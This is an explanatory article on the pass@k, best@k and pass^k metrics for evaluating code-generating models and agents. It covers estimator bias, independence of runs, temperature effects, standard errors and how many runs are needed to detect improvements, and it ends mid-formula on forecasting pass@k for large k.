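# Pass@k and best@k: measuring code generation when the verifier is imperfect

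## What pass@k and best@k measure

Pass@k and best@k are two scores for systems that write computer programs. For each programming problem, the system produces k separate solutions. Pass@k counts the problem as solved if at least one of them is correct. Best@k counts it only if some ranking method, without using the answer key, puts a correct solution first. The two scores can differ widely for the same system on the same problems. The systems are nearly always large language models, and many now work as agents that read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until they submit a result.

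### Running the code, more than once

Researchers used to evaluate generated code by comparing it with a reference program, either exactly or with an approximate measure such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. This works badly because many different programs do the same thing. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat et al., 2019) notes that "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" behave identically. A text comparison marks one of them wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, found that the BLEU scores of correct and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

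The HumanEval benchmark evaluates generated programs by running them. It has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test is a small program that calls the generated code on a known input and checks the output. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, which is roughly how programmers decide whether to accept each other's work. "Correct" therefore means "passed the tests", and tests can be wrong.

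A language model may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most likely token. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that two completions of the same prompt may differ by only a renamed variable or by the whole algorithm.

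A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. At temperature 0, one agent's success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute this to how the model is served, including rounding in parallel arithmetic and the batching of requests. Two runs on the same bug often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small difference then grows into a different fix.

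We can therefore speak of a system's chance of solving a given task. For three HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues put Codex's chance of success on a single try at 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. One try at the 0.17 problem will usually fail, but ten independent tries will produce at least one success about 84% of the time.

### Tasks, pools, graders and selectors

A task is one programming problem, such as a function to write or a reported bug to fix. A candidate, or sample, is one complete solution that a system generates for a task. For an agent, it is the result of one full run, however many files and commands it involved. The candidates for one task make up its pool. By convention, n is the size of the pool, c is the number of correct candidates in it, and k is the number of tries the score allows.

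A unit test should never be counted as a candidate when computing pass@k. Jiang and colleagues built much of their paper around this mistake. They took a submission that passed 4 of its 10 tests, treated the tests as ten tries, and got a pass@5 of 0.976. Another submission, which passed 2 of its 5 tests, scored 1.000. Neither program had solved its task. The submissions were synthetic, so the demonstration shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

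The grader decides the reported score. In most benchmarks it is a set of hidden tests, which the system cannot see while it works. Before grading, the selector picks one candidate from the pool, and only that candidate goes to the grader. A selector might be a second model that scores each candidate, a vote among the candidates, or the tests that came with the project. Graders and selectors are both verifiers, and unit tests can serve as either, so it is easy to lose track of which role they played in a particular experiment. A selector may use only what would be available when somebody needed the code, while a grader may use the answer key. An oracle is a hypothetical selector that has the answer key, so it picks a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one.

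### Four tasks, four candidates each

Take an invented benchmark of four tasks, with four candidates per task and a selector that picks one from each pool.

| Task | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D | Selector's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct | B, correct |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong | C, correct |
| 3 | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong | D, wrong |
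| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | A, wrong |

- Pass@1 is the chance that a single candidate is correct, averaged over tasks. The four chances are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, so pass@1 is 37.5%.
- Pass@4 is the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate among the four. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 qualify: 75%.
- Best@4 is the share of tasks where the selector's pick is correct. That leaves tasks 1 and 2: 50%.
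- Pass^4 (read "pass hat four") is the share of tasks where all four candidates are correct. Only task 1 qualifies: 25%.

The same sixteen programs give four figures between 25% and 75%. Here the pool contains exactly k candidates, so each figure can be read directly from the table. Evaluators who generate more than k candidates use a formula that averages over every way of drawing k of them.

With k = 1, best@1, pass@1 and pass^1 are the same number because each pool holds only one candidate. A selector that picks at random also scores pass@1 on average, because its chance of success on a task is the share of correct candidates in the pool, and pass@1 is defined as the average of those shares. A single round of random picks can score higher or lower. In the grid, a random selector would always solve task 1, never solve task 4, and solve tasks 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. It would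 score 50% or better in 7 rounds out of 16, so the invented selector's 50% is no evidence that it can tell good code from bad.

A selector can also do worse than chance. If the selector had picked wrong candidates in both task 2 and task 3, best@4 would have been 25%, which equals pass^4 and is the lowest score these pools allow. Chen and colleagues found that ranking Codex's samples by the total log-probability of their tokens, roughly the probability the model assigned to the whole text, sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random.

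No selector can pick a correct candidate that isn't in the pool, so pass@k is a ceiling on best@k when both figures come from the same pools and the same grader. Suppose somebody takes the 75% above from strict hidden tests, then scores the selector's picks with looser tests that accept the wrong programs in tasks 3 and 4. Best@4 becomes 100%, above the pass@4 of 75%. Even with the same strict tests, best@4 can exceed pass@4 if it comes from fresh pools and the four new tries for task 4 include a correct candidate.

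In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) compared ways of picking from the same 16 candidates for each SWE-bench Verified task. The candidates came from Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the benchmark's own tests graded every pick. Random picking solved 22.6% of tasks and an oracle solved 51.4%. Their selector, a model that marked each candidate against a checklist without access to those tests, solved 40.6%. The random and oracle scores are the floor and ceiling for judging that result.

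### Where the names come from

Chen and colleagues somewhat loosely credited pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, whose paper *SPoC* doesn't use the name. *SPoC* reports "success rate at B", where B is a budget of trials and each trial is one compilation and one run against public tests. The system tried programs in order of estimated probability until one passed the public tests. It had to submit a single final program, which was graded on the public tests and a further hidden set. A budget of 100 trials raised the success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. In present terms, the public tests were the selector and the full set was the grader, so the measure is related to best@k.

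The current definition of pass@k comes from the Codex paper, which counts a problem as solved if any of k samples passes the unit tests. Chen and colleagues described this as letting an oracle that knows the unit tests choose the best of the k samples. They also considered the case with no oracle, such as an autocomplete tool that must show the user one suggestion. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when the model's own average log-probability chose the sample and 77.5% when the unit tests did. The 44.5% figure is a best@100 score, though the paper did not use that term.

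*Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022) uses a more general notation, pass@k,n, for the probability that a correct program is among the top k after a system generates n programs and a scoring function ranks them. Best@k is the special case where the system generates k programs and only the top-ranked one counts. The paired names come from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses Pass@k to measure whether the agent finds a solution and Best@k to measure how well a trained verifier picks it out. Pass@k is the upper bound on Best@k.

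Papers use these terms inconsistently, and the word "best" causes the most confusion. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of infrastructure repair, reports a "Best-of-N" score, which is the share of tasks on which the best of three attempts reaches a set threshold. The grader's own scores alone determine which attempt is best, so this is pass@3. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) describes Pass@k itself as generating k solutions and picking the best one, though it adds that the ground-truth tests define "best". If the tests that award the score also chose the candidate, the figure is pass@k whatever its label.

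Some papers use other names for these metrics. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@k "coverage" and uses "precision", more loosely than in statistics, for the separate ability to pick out the correct samples. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), avg@K is pass@1, and cons@K is the accuracy of a majority vote, which is best@k with voting as the selector. Jiang and colleagues renamed the correctly computed pass@k "reliability@k" and described it as the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds, but their formula gives the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

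All these scores need a yes-or-no verdict on each candidate, but some graders award partial credit, and an average of partial scores is not a pass@1. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four of the seven models averaged between 32.2% and 40.0% with partial credit, while only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs earned full marks. *InfraBench* has a score called "Attempt Pass@τ", where τ is the mark that counts as a pass, not the number of tries.

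### Which figure to ask for

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, summarize pass@k as "Can retries rescue the task?" That is the right question for someone who can check every candidate reliably and easily. Brown and colleagues give the example of formal proofs, where a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt automatically, so one correct proof among the attempts is enough. By contrast, *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) reports pass@1 in most of its experiments because pass@k amounts to filtering programs through the hidden tests, which is help the method would not otherwise have.

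Someone who will receive one program chosen from several needs best@k, reported with the selector used. Someone who will run an agent once and use the result needs pass@1. Pass^k is for work that has to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, because one good answer in eight isn't enough for their users. On the paper's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

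The ranking of current systems depends on the metric. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave each agent four tries at each of 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws in real code. Their results form a larger version of the grid above. The table's pass^4 values are calculated from their counts of tasks passed on all four tries.

| System | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
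|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solves the most tasks at least once, and GPT-6 Astra has the most tasks solved on every try, though it leads by only six tasks out of 250. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@4 but more than 18 points lower on pass^4, because its results on the same task vary much more from try to try.

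The table has no best@4 column because the benchmark has no selector. Its grader runs exploits that the researchers wrote for flaws they had planted. A company auditing its own code for unknown flaws would not have these exploits, so if it ran Claude Opus 5.5 four times, it would need another way to choose among the four patches. How much of the 79.2% it kept would depend on how well it chose.

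## Estimating pass@k from samples

The four-task grid shows pass@1 and pass@4 directly, but pass@2 requires a short calculation. Task 2 has one correct candidate among its four. Three of the six possible pairs include it, so a random pair solves the task half the time. The same is true of task 3, while task 1 always succeeds and task 4 never does. Averaging 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 gives a pass@2 of 50%.

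The general method does this counting with a formula:

1. Choose n, the number of candidates per task, with n at least k. Generate all of them with the same setup.
2. Grade every candidate and count the correct ones, c.
3. For each task, compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).
4. Average the results over all tasks.

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. C(n, k) is the number of groups of k candidates in the pool, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only wrong candidates. C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is therefore the share of groups that fail, and one minus it is the share with at least one correct candidate. With ten candidates, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 groups, of which 56 have no correct candidate, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%.

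The formula comes from Chen and colleagues, who used n = 200 and values of k up to 100 for Codex. The older method was to generate exactly k candidates and record whether any passed. This is the special case n = k, where the formula gives 1 if any candidate passed and 0 otherwise. That estimate is correct on average but varies widely between runs, which is why they generated more candidates. Few evaluators have the compute for 200 runs per task. Abi-Karam and Hao (2025), in *HLS-Eval*, a benchmark of C++ code for designing hardware, generated five candidates per design and reported pass@1 and pass@5. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, a study of training on mathematics problems, used n of at least 2k.

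### Why the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Suppose a system solves a task with probability p on each try. Then k independent tries all fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the task's true pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k.

Any particular group of five from a pool of ten candidates, say candidates 1 to 5, consists of five independent tries, so it contains a success with exactly the true pass@5 probability. The same is true of all 252 possible groups. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but even so, the expected value of their average is the average of their expected values. The share of groups with a success therefore equals the true pass@5 on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025) give this proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a Google DeepMind paper on training models to raise pass@k. The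 original proof by Chen and colleagues uses algebra on the binomial distribution.

The argument needs at least one group of k tries, so n must be at least k. Walder and Karkhanis also show that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k. The expected value of anything computed from n tries is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. Estimating pass@20 from five tries per task therefore requires assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and the result is a forecast.

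The binomial numbers get large quickly. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and dividing such numbers directly can overflow or lose precision. Software uses an equivalent product instead:

1 − (1 − k/(n−c+1)) × (1 − k/(n−c+2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

The product has one factor for each correct candidate. If we pick five of ten candidates at random and two of the ten are correct, the first correct one is left out with probability 1 − 5/10 = 1/2. If it is left out, the second is one of nine remaining candidates, five of which are picked, so it is left out with probability 4/9. Both are left out with probability 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, so the estimate is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9, the same 77.8% as before.

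Abi-Karam and Hao print this as a Python function with a guard that returns 1 whenever n − c, the number of wrong candidates, is less than k. The guard is correct when n is at least k, because every group of k candidates must then include a correct one. When n is less than k, the function returns 1 even if the task is unsolved. For example, with five candidates, all wrong, it returns a pass@10 of 1 because five is less than ten. An evaluator who loses a few agent runs to crashes and uses the reduced n could make this error without noticing, so it is worth first checking that n is at least k on every task.

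### The shortcut and its bias

A simpler-looking method is to estimate p by c/n and put that into the formula for the true value, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues warned against this method in the paper that introduced the correct estimator.

Suppose each candidate's true chance of success is 0.2, so pass@5 is 67.2%, and an evaluator generates ten candidates. The table lists the possible outcomes.

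| Correct candidates out of 10 | How often this happens | Subset formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 91.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 97.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 99.6% or more | 96.9% or more |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 67.2% | 59.4% |

The shortcut's estimate is almost eight points too low on average. But an evaluator who sees two correct candidates out of ten gets 67.2% from the shortcut, exactly the true value, and 77.8% from the subset formula. The shortcut is more accurate in this case only because two out of ten happens to match the true rate, which the evaluator can't know. Bias depends on the average over all possible results, shown in the bottom row, so no single result can reveal it.

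The shortcut is biased because the curve 1 − (1−p)^k climbs steeply at first and then flattens. One success fewer than expected lowers the shortcut's answer by 26 points, while one more raises it by only 16, so the errors don't cancel. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, derive the bias from this curvature using Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. Chen and colleagues also explain it as a result of drawing k candidates from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw, which lets the same wrong candidate use up several tries.

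The curve for pass^k bends the other way, so the shortcut (c/n)^k overestimates it on average. A task with a true success chance of 0.8 has a pass^5 of 32.8%, but the shortcut averages 40.6% with ten candidates. The unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k candidates in which every candidate is correct.

Li and colleagues also reject the shortcut for pass@k because of its excessive variance, but the problem seems to be its bias. In the example above, the shortcut's results have a standard deviation of about 27 points, against 29 for the subset formula. On one task, that smaller spread even makes up for the bias. Averaged over a benchmark of 164 such tasks, the standard deviation falls to about two points, but the eight-point bias remains. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about pass^k. The shortcut's standard error measures scatter around its own average, so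 a small standard error doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

The bias also depends on n, so it can distort comparisons between models sampled different numbers of times. *PythonSaga* (Yadav, Beniwal and Singh, 2024), a benchmark of 185 Python problems, used 20 samples per problem for every model, but notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 for open models and 20 for models behind a paid interface. If a model has a 0.1 chance of solving a task, its true pass@10 is 65.1%. The unbiased formula averages that value at either sample size, but the shortcut averages 64.3% with 200 samples and 56.8% with 20, so two equally good models would appear more than seven points apart. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, and the bias disappears.

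### Apply the formula first, then average

Pass@k must be computed for each task before averaging across tasks. If a benchmark has two tasks, one that the system always solves and one that it never solves, retrying changes neither result, so pass@5 is 50%. Averaging the success rates first gives 0.5, which leads to an incorrect pass@5 of 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%. Pooling the counts also gives the wrong result. With ten candidates per task, ten of the twenty are correct, and the subset formula gives 98.4%.

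The same curvature causes this error, but in the opposite direction. Applying the formula to an average of unequal success rates gives a higher answer than averaging the formula's results. Chen and colleagues may have contributed slightly to the mistake by calling the quantity in the shortcut an estimate of "pass@1", which many readers will take to mean the benchmark-wide figure, although their derivation applies to one problem at a time.

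Real benchmarks can come close to the two-task example. In *HLS-Eval*, DeepSeek V3 wrote hardware code that passed its test program 63.3% of the time, and its pass@5 was 65.9%. Calculating pass@5 from the 63.3% alone would have given 99.3%. Llama 3 8B, asked to add labels to the loops in existing code, scored 39.3% on both pass@1 and pass@5. With five samples per design, the two scores can be equal only if, for each design, all five samples passed or all five failed. Readers can't work out pass@5 from a published pass@1.

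### What counts as an independent try

The unbiasedness proof assumes that all n candidates for a task are independent draws from one fixed setup, each with the same chance of success. That chance can differ between tasks. Evaluators can violate the assumption in several ways when they test agents.

Memory is probably the most common source of dependence between tries. An agent that reads the log of its failed first attempt has a different chance of success on the second, but the subset formula would still count groups such as tries 1, 4 and 7 as if they could have happened on their own. The fix is to treat the whole chain of tries as one candidate. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) did this in *Pdb or Not to Be*, which compared two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, one with a command shell and one with an interactive debugger. Each run could go through ten stages, with a written summary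 and the edited files carried over from one to the next, and counted as a single try. Every run started in a fresh container with the same copy of the repository. Jiang and colleagues note that agents leave side effects in their environment, so the evaluator has to reset it between runs.

Stopping early also breaks the assumption. The number of samples n has to be fixed in advance, so generating candidates only until one passes, to save money, biases the estimate. If the chance of success is 0.2 and sampling stops at the first success, c/n averages about 40%, double the true rate.

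Duplicate samples can make a pass@k estimate misleading. At temperature 0, a model's outputs are often identical or nearly so, and ten of them may carry little more information than one. If the output never varies, the formula correctly gives pass@k equal to pass@1 for every k, but that figure does not show how the system would do with retries at a higher temperature. A worse case is a server that caches a response generated at a normal temperature and returns it ten times. With a success chance of 0.2, the ten copies are all correct 20% of the time and all wrong otherwise, so the pass@5 estimate averages 20% when it should average 67.2%. Deleting the duplicates does not solve the problem, because a correct program that the model writes often would then count only once.

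Finally, all the samples for a task should come from the same setup. If five candidates are sampled at temperature 0.2 and five at 0.8, the formula averages over groups that mix the two settings, and the result isn't the pass@k of either. Even the wording of the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) may matter. Jiang and colleagues ran one Claude model under two system prompts that differed only in the name they gave the agent, and got pass@5 scores of 0.988 and 0.793. They used ten tasks with eight runs each, so the gap amounts to about two tasks, and chance could account for some of it.

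Sometimes the question is whether one try each from two different agents beats two tries from the same agent. If the agents succeed c₁ and c₂ times in n runs each, Magnuson and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of a mixed pair succeeds as 1 − (1 − c₁/n)(1 − c₂/n). This resembles the shortcut but is unbiased, because each pool supplies only one candidate, so the same one can't appear twice. In a single run of each, the debugger agent seemed to fix bugs that the shell agent couldn't, but three runs of each showed that most of this was luck. With Nemotron-3-Ultra as the model, two shell runs solved 62.7% of tasks and a mixed pair solved 60.3%; with GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 64.7% and 60.0%.

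### Temperature and k

Pass@k needs only one success, so unlike pass@1, it rewards variety among the candidates. Chen and colleagues sampled from Codex at several temperatures and found that the best temperature rose with k. For a version with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Those values come from a small 2021 model that completed single functions, and there's no particular reason to expect the same numbers from a current agent. The reason behind the pattern is more general, though. Walder and Karkhanis found a similar trade-off in training. When they trained Gemma 2 9B to maximize pass@1, it scored 22.2% on pass@1 and 42.6% on pass@16 on a set of mathematics problems. When they trained it to maximize pass@8 instead, pass@1 fell slightly to 20.7% and pass@16 rose to 48.4%.

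When an evaluator reports several values of k from one batch of samples, the temperature will suit some of them better than others. Codex, for example, scored 37.7% with one sample and 77.5% with 100, both from samples at temperature 0.8. Tuning the temperature separately for each k is fair if the report gives the temperatures and each score comes from samples at a single temperature. Choosing the best of several temperatures on the benchmark itself raises the score a little, because some of the best temperature's advantage will be luck. Chen and colleagues did this for the rival model GPT-Neo, taking its best result from three temperatures.

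### Counting tests as tries

Jiang and colleagues diagnosed the mistake of counting unit tests as tries. This badly violates the assumption of independence, because all the tests run against one program. Their scores of 0.976 and 1.000 follow from the subset formula. With ten tests and four passes, 6 of the 252 groups of five contain only failures, so the score is 1 − 6/252, or 0.976. With five tests and two passes, the only group of five includes both passes, so the score is 1.000. Both submissions passed 40% of their tests, so the scores differ only because one test suite is longer.

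Jiang and colleagues write that current implementations compute pass@k from test counts instead of runs, but the faulty code they analyze is from CodeBench, their own framework. Their main result, that the error inflates scores by between 0.85 and 0.97, comes from a synthetic benchmark in which a random-number generator produced the results of three simulated agents on ten tasks. Pass@5 averaged 0.966 when computed from test counts and 0.042 when computed from runs. A simulated run succeeded only if it passed at least 95% of its tests, so most runs passed many tests but still failed, which made a very large gap inevitable.

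Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran once on each of five real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. It fixed one, although its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average. One of the failed patches passed all 644 tests of behavior that already worked and failed both tests of the bug itself. Counting those 646 tests as 646 tries would give the unfixed bug a pass@5 of 1.000, because every group of five would contain a pass. Readers can usually spot this error by checking the number of runs per task, since a benchmark that ran each task once can't have measured five tries.

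## Putting error bars on pass@k and forecasting larger k

The four-task grid gave a pass@2 of 50%. Rerunning the same system on these tasks would probably give a different figure, and so would evaluating it on four other tasks of the same kind. More runs per task reduce the error from variation between runs, but only more tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

### Runs and tasks

Suppose a benchmark has M tasks, the system has a chance p of solving each one, and the evaluator runs every task n times. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the mean pass rate, which is the square of its standard error:

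variance = V/M + W/(n × M)

V is the variance of p across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p), which is largest when single runs are hardest to predict. The number of runs n appears only in the second term, so V/M would remain even with infinitely many runs.

One simulation had 20 tasks, with success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 runs of each. The mean pass rate was 48.25%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct one.

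The formula shows where the 0.025 comes from. With chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, which gives these standard errors for three ways of spending 400 runs:

| Design | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these particular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 6.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 80 tasks, 5 runs each | 3.8 points | 2.0 points |
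| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.8 is the expected value, and the 7.3 came from one simulated data set. Someone who uses the first design but treats every run as a new task will calculate the error of the last design.

The right-hand column is enough to judge whether a new version of an agent beats the old one on SWE-bench Verified, since both versions face the same 500 bugs. Predicting how the agent will do on next month's bugs requires the middle column. That column also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of work in question. Benchmark authors usually pick tasks by hand, and more runs won't correct an unrepresentative choice.

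The middle column is easy to calculate from real data, for pass@k as well as pass@1. It is the standard deviation of the unbiased per-task estimates across tasks, divided by the square root of M, and it already includes both sources of error. For pass@2 in the four-task grid, the estimates are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so their standard deviation is 0.41 and the standard error is 20 points.

The evaluator needs W for the right-hand column. The product p(1 − p) is the chance that one try fails and the next succeeds, which is how much a second try raises the chance of solving the task. W therefore equals pass@2 minus pass@1. If this gap is ten points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the score from a single run of each task has a standard deviation of √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points.

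For a strong system the two errors can differ a lot. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks, which involve operating a desktop computer. The model earned full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two tasks, and never on the other six. Based on these counts, the score of a single pass through the benchmark has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. As an estimate of the model's average score on tasks of this kind, the result still has a standard error of 4.6 points, because the benchmark has only 50 tasks.

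Weaker systems are less steady. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, at 32 test points. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. Those 16 are half of the total, although the paper describes them as a small set of unstable points.

### The variance of the pass@k estimate

For k above 1, the subset formula averages over overlapping groups of runs, so its variance needs a little more work. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact value for one task:

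variance = sum over r from 1 to k of h(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)]

where h(r) = C(k, r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)

Two groups of k runs drawn at random from the same n runs share exactly r runs with probability h(r). Together they contain 2k − r different runs, so both groups fail completely with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If they had no runs in common, that probability would be (1 − p)^(2k). The difference is the covariance created by the shared runs, and the variance of the pass@k estimate is the sum of these covariances over all r, weighted by h(r). When k is 1, the sum reduces to p(1 − p)/n.

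For a task with a success chance of 0.2, the pass@5 estimate has a standard deviation of 47 points with five runs, 29 points with ten and 19 points with twenty. The five-run figure is so large because n = k, so the estimate can only be 0% or 100%.

Evaluators don't know p, so they substitute c/n, which makes the standard error misleading when c/n is near 0 or 1. If all ten runs fail, the calculated standard error is zero, as if the evaluator knew that the task was impossible. But a system with a 26% chance per try would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty, and its true pass@5 would be 78%. The standard deviation across tasks, described above, avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a separate error for each task.

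### How many runs a small improvement needs

Most papers on coding agents report one run per task. To test how reliable such scores are, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop). They tested each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend, running each of the twelve resulting setups ten times on all 500 tasks.

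The best and worst of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, close to the 1.4 in the example above. Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B on the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2.

On that scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, a difference much too large to be noise. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and 63.8% respectively, and ten runs at each temperature weren't enough to distinguish the two scores.

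The number of runs needed to detect a true difference Δ between two agents, when σ is the standard deviation of a single-run score, is

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. At the smallest σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a one-point improvement takes 8 runs, and at the largest it takes 51. Each run is a full pass through 500 tasks, so 36 runs require 18,000 attempts per agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so the growth is quadratic, although Bjarnason and colleagues call it exponential.

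By the same formula, one run of each agent can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Many published improvements are smaller than that. On a smaller benchmark of 50 tasks with similar difficulty, σ would rise to about 4.7 points, and reliably detecting a two-point improvement would take around 90 runs per agent.

Newer systems' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimization, ran eight agents three times on each task and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across rounds. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored from 32.7% to 40.2% but came first in every round. The second and last places didn't change either, and only agents with similar scores swapped places.

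*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, proposes a more radical response to unstable rankings. It would replace pass@k with an estimate of each model's underlying chance of success and a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. That seems sensible for ranking models, but someone who plans to retry still needs to know how much retries raise the chance of success.

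### A gain that fades as k grows

Milletarì and Kundu applied their formulas to Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The Thinkingbox benchmark has 507 business tasks in five areas, such as retail and banking support. Pass@1 rose in all five areas, by between 3.9 and 14.5 points, with standard errors of about one point. At k = 5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions included zero. At k = 20, the two versions scored almost the same.

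Some of this fading is arithmetic. If training raises the chance of passing a task on one attempt from 0.4 to 0.6, pass@1 gains 20 points but pass@5 gains only 7, from 92% to 99%. By k = 20, both versions almost always succeed at least once. At large k, pass@k therefore reflects mainly changes on very hard tasks and hides improvements on tasks the system could already solve sometimes.

The result therefore fits Milletarì and Kundu's preferred explanation that training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. The estimates of pass^k also rose more noticeably than those of pass@k. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the two versions are equal, and a modest gain or loss in coverage would also fit the data. Milletarì and Kundu also found that some tasks with low pass rates improved after training and a few got worse. The base model's pass@20 doesn't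 limit what further training could achieve, either.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes efficiency improvement, which means solving the same tasks more reliably, from capability expansion, which means solving a task that the base model can't solve with any number of tries. No experiment with finite k can establish capability expansion. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task on each try will fail twenty times in a row 98% of the time, just as it would if the task were impossible for it. As Brown and colleagues point out, a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve everything. In practice, "can't solve" is therefore only meaningful for a given budget, such as 256 tries.

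Results that state a sampling budget are mixed. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also found small gains or losses in pass@256 from ordinary reinforcement learning, but more consistent gains from a method that adjusts the training problems to ones the model can almost solve. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent's best score in two tries beat the base model's best score in sixteen. So the fading that Milletarì and Kundu observed does not always occur with reinforcement learning.

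### Forecasting beyond the samples

The methods so far need n to be at least k, but sometimes people want to know about a much larger k. A company with millions of users may care about a failure that happens once in ten thousand tries, and can't afford to sample that often on every task.

Brown and colleagues looked for a regular pattern that would make forecasts possible. They generated up to 10,000 samples per task from small open models on mathematics and programming problems. For most models and tasks, the curve of pass@k was close to

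log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b

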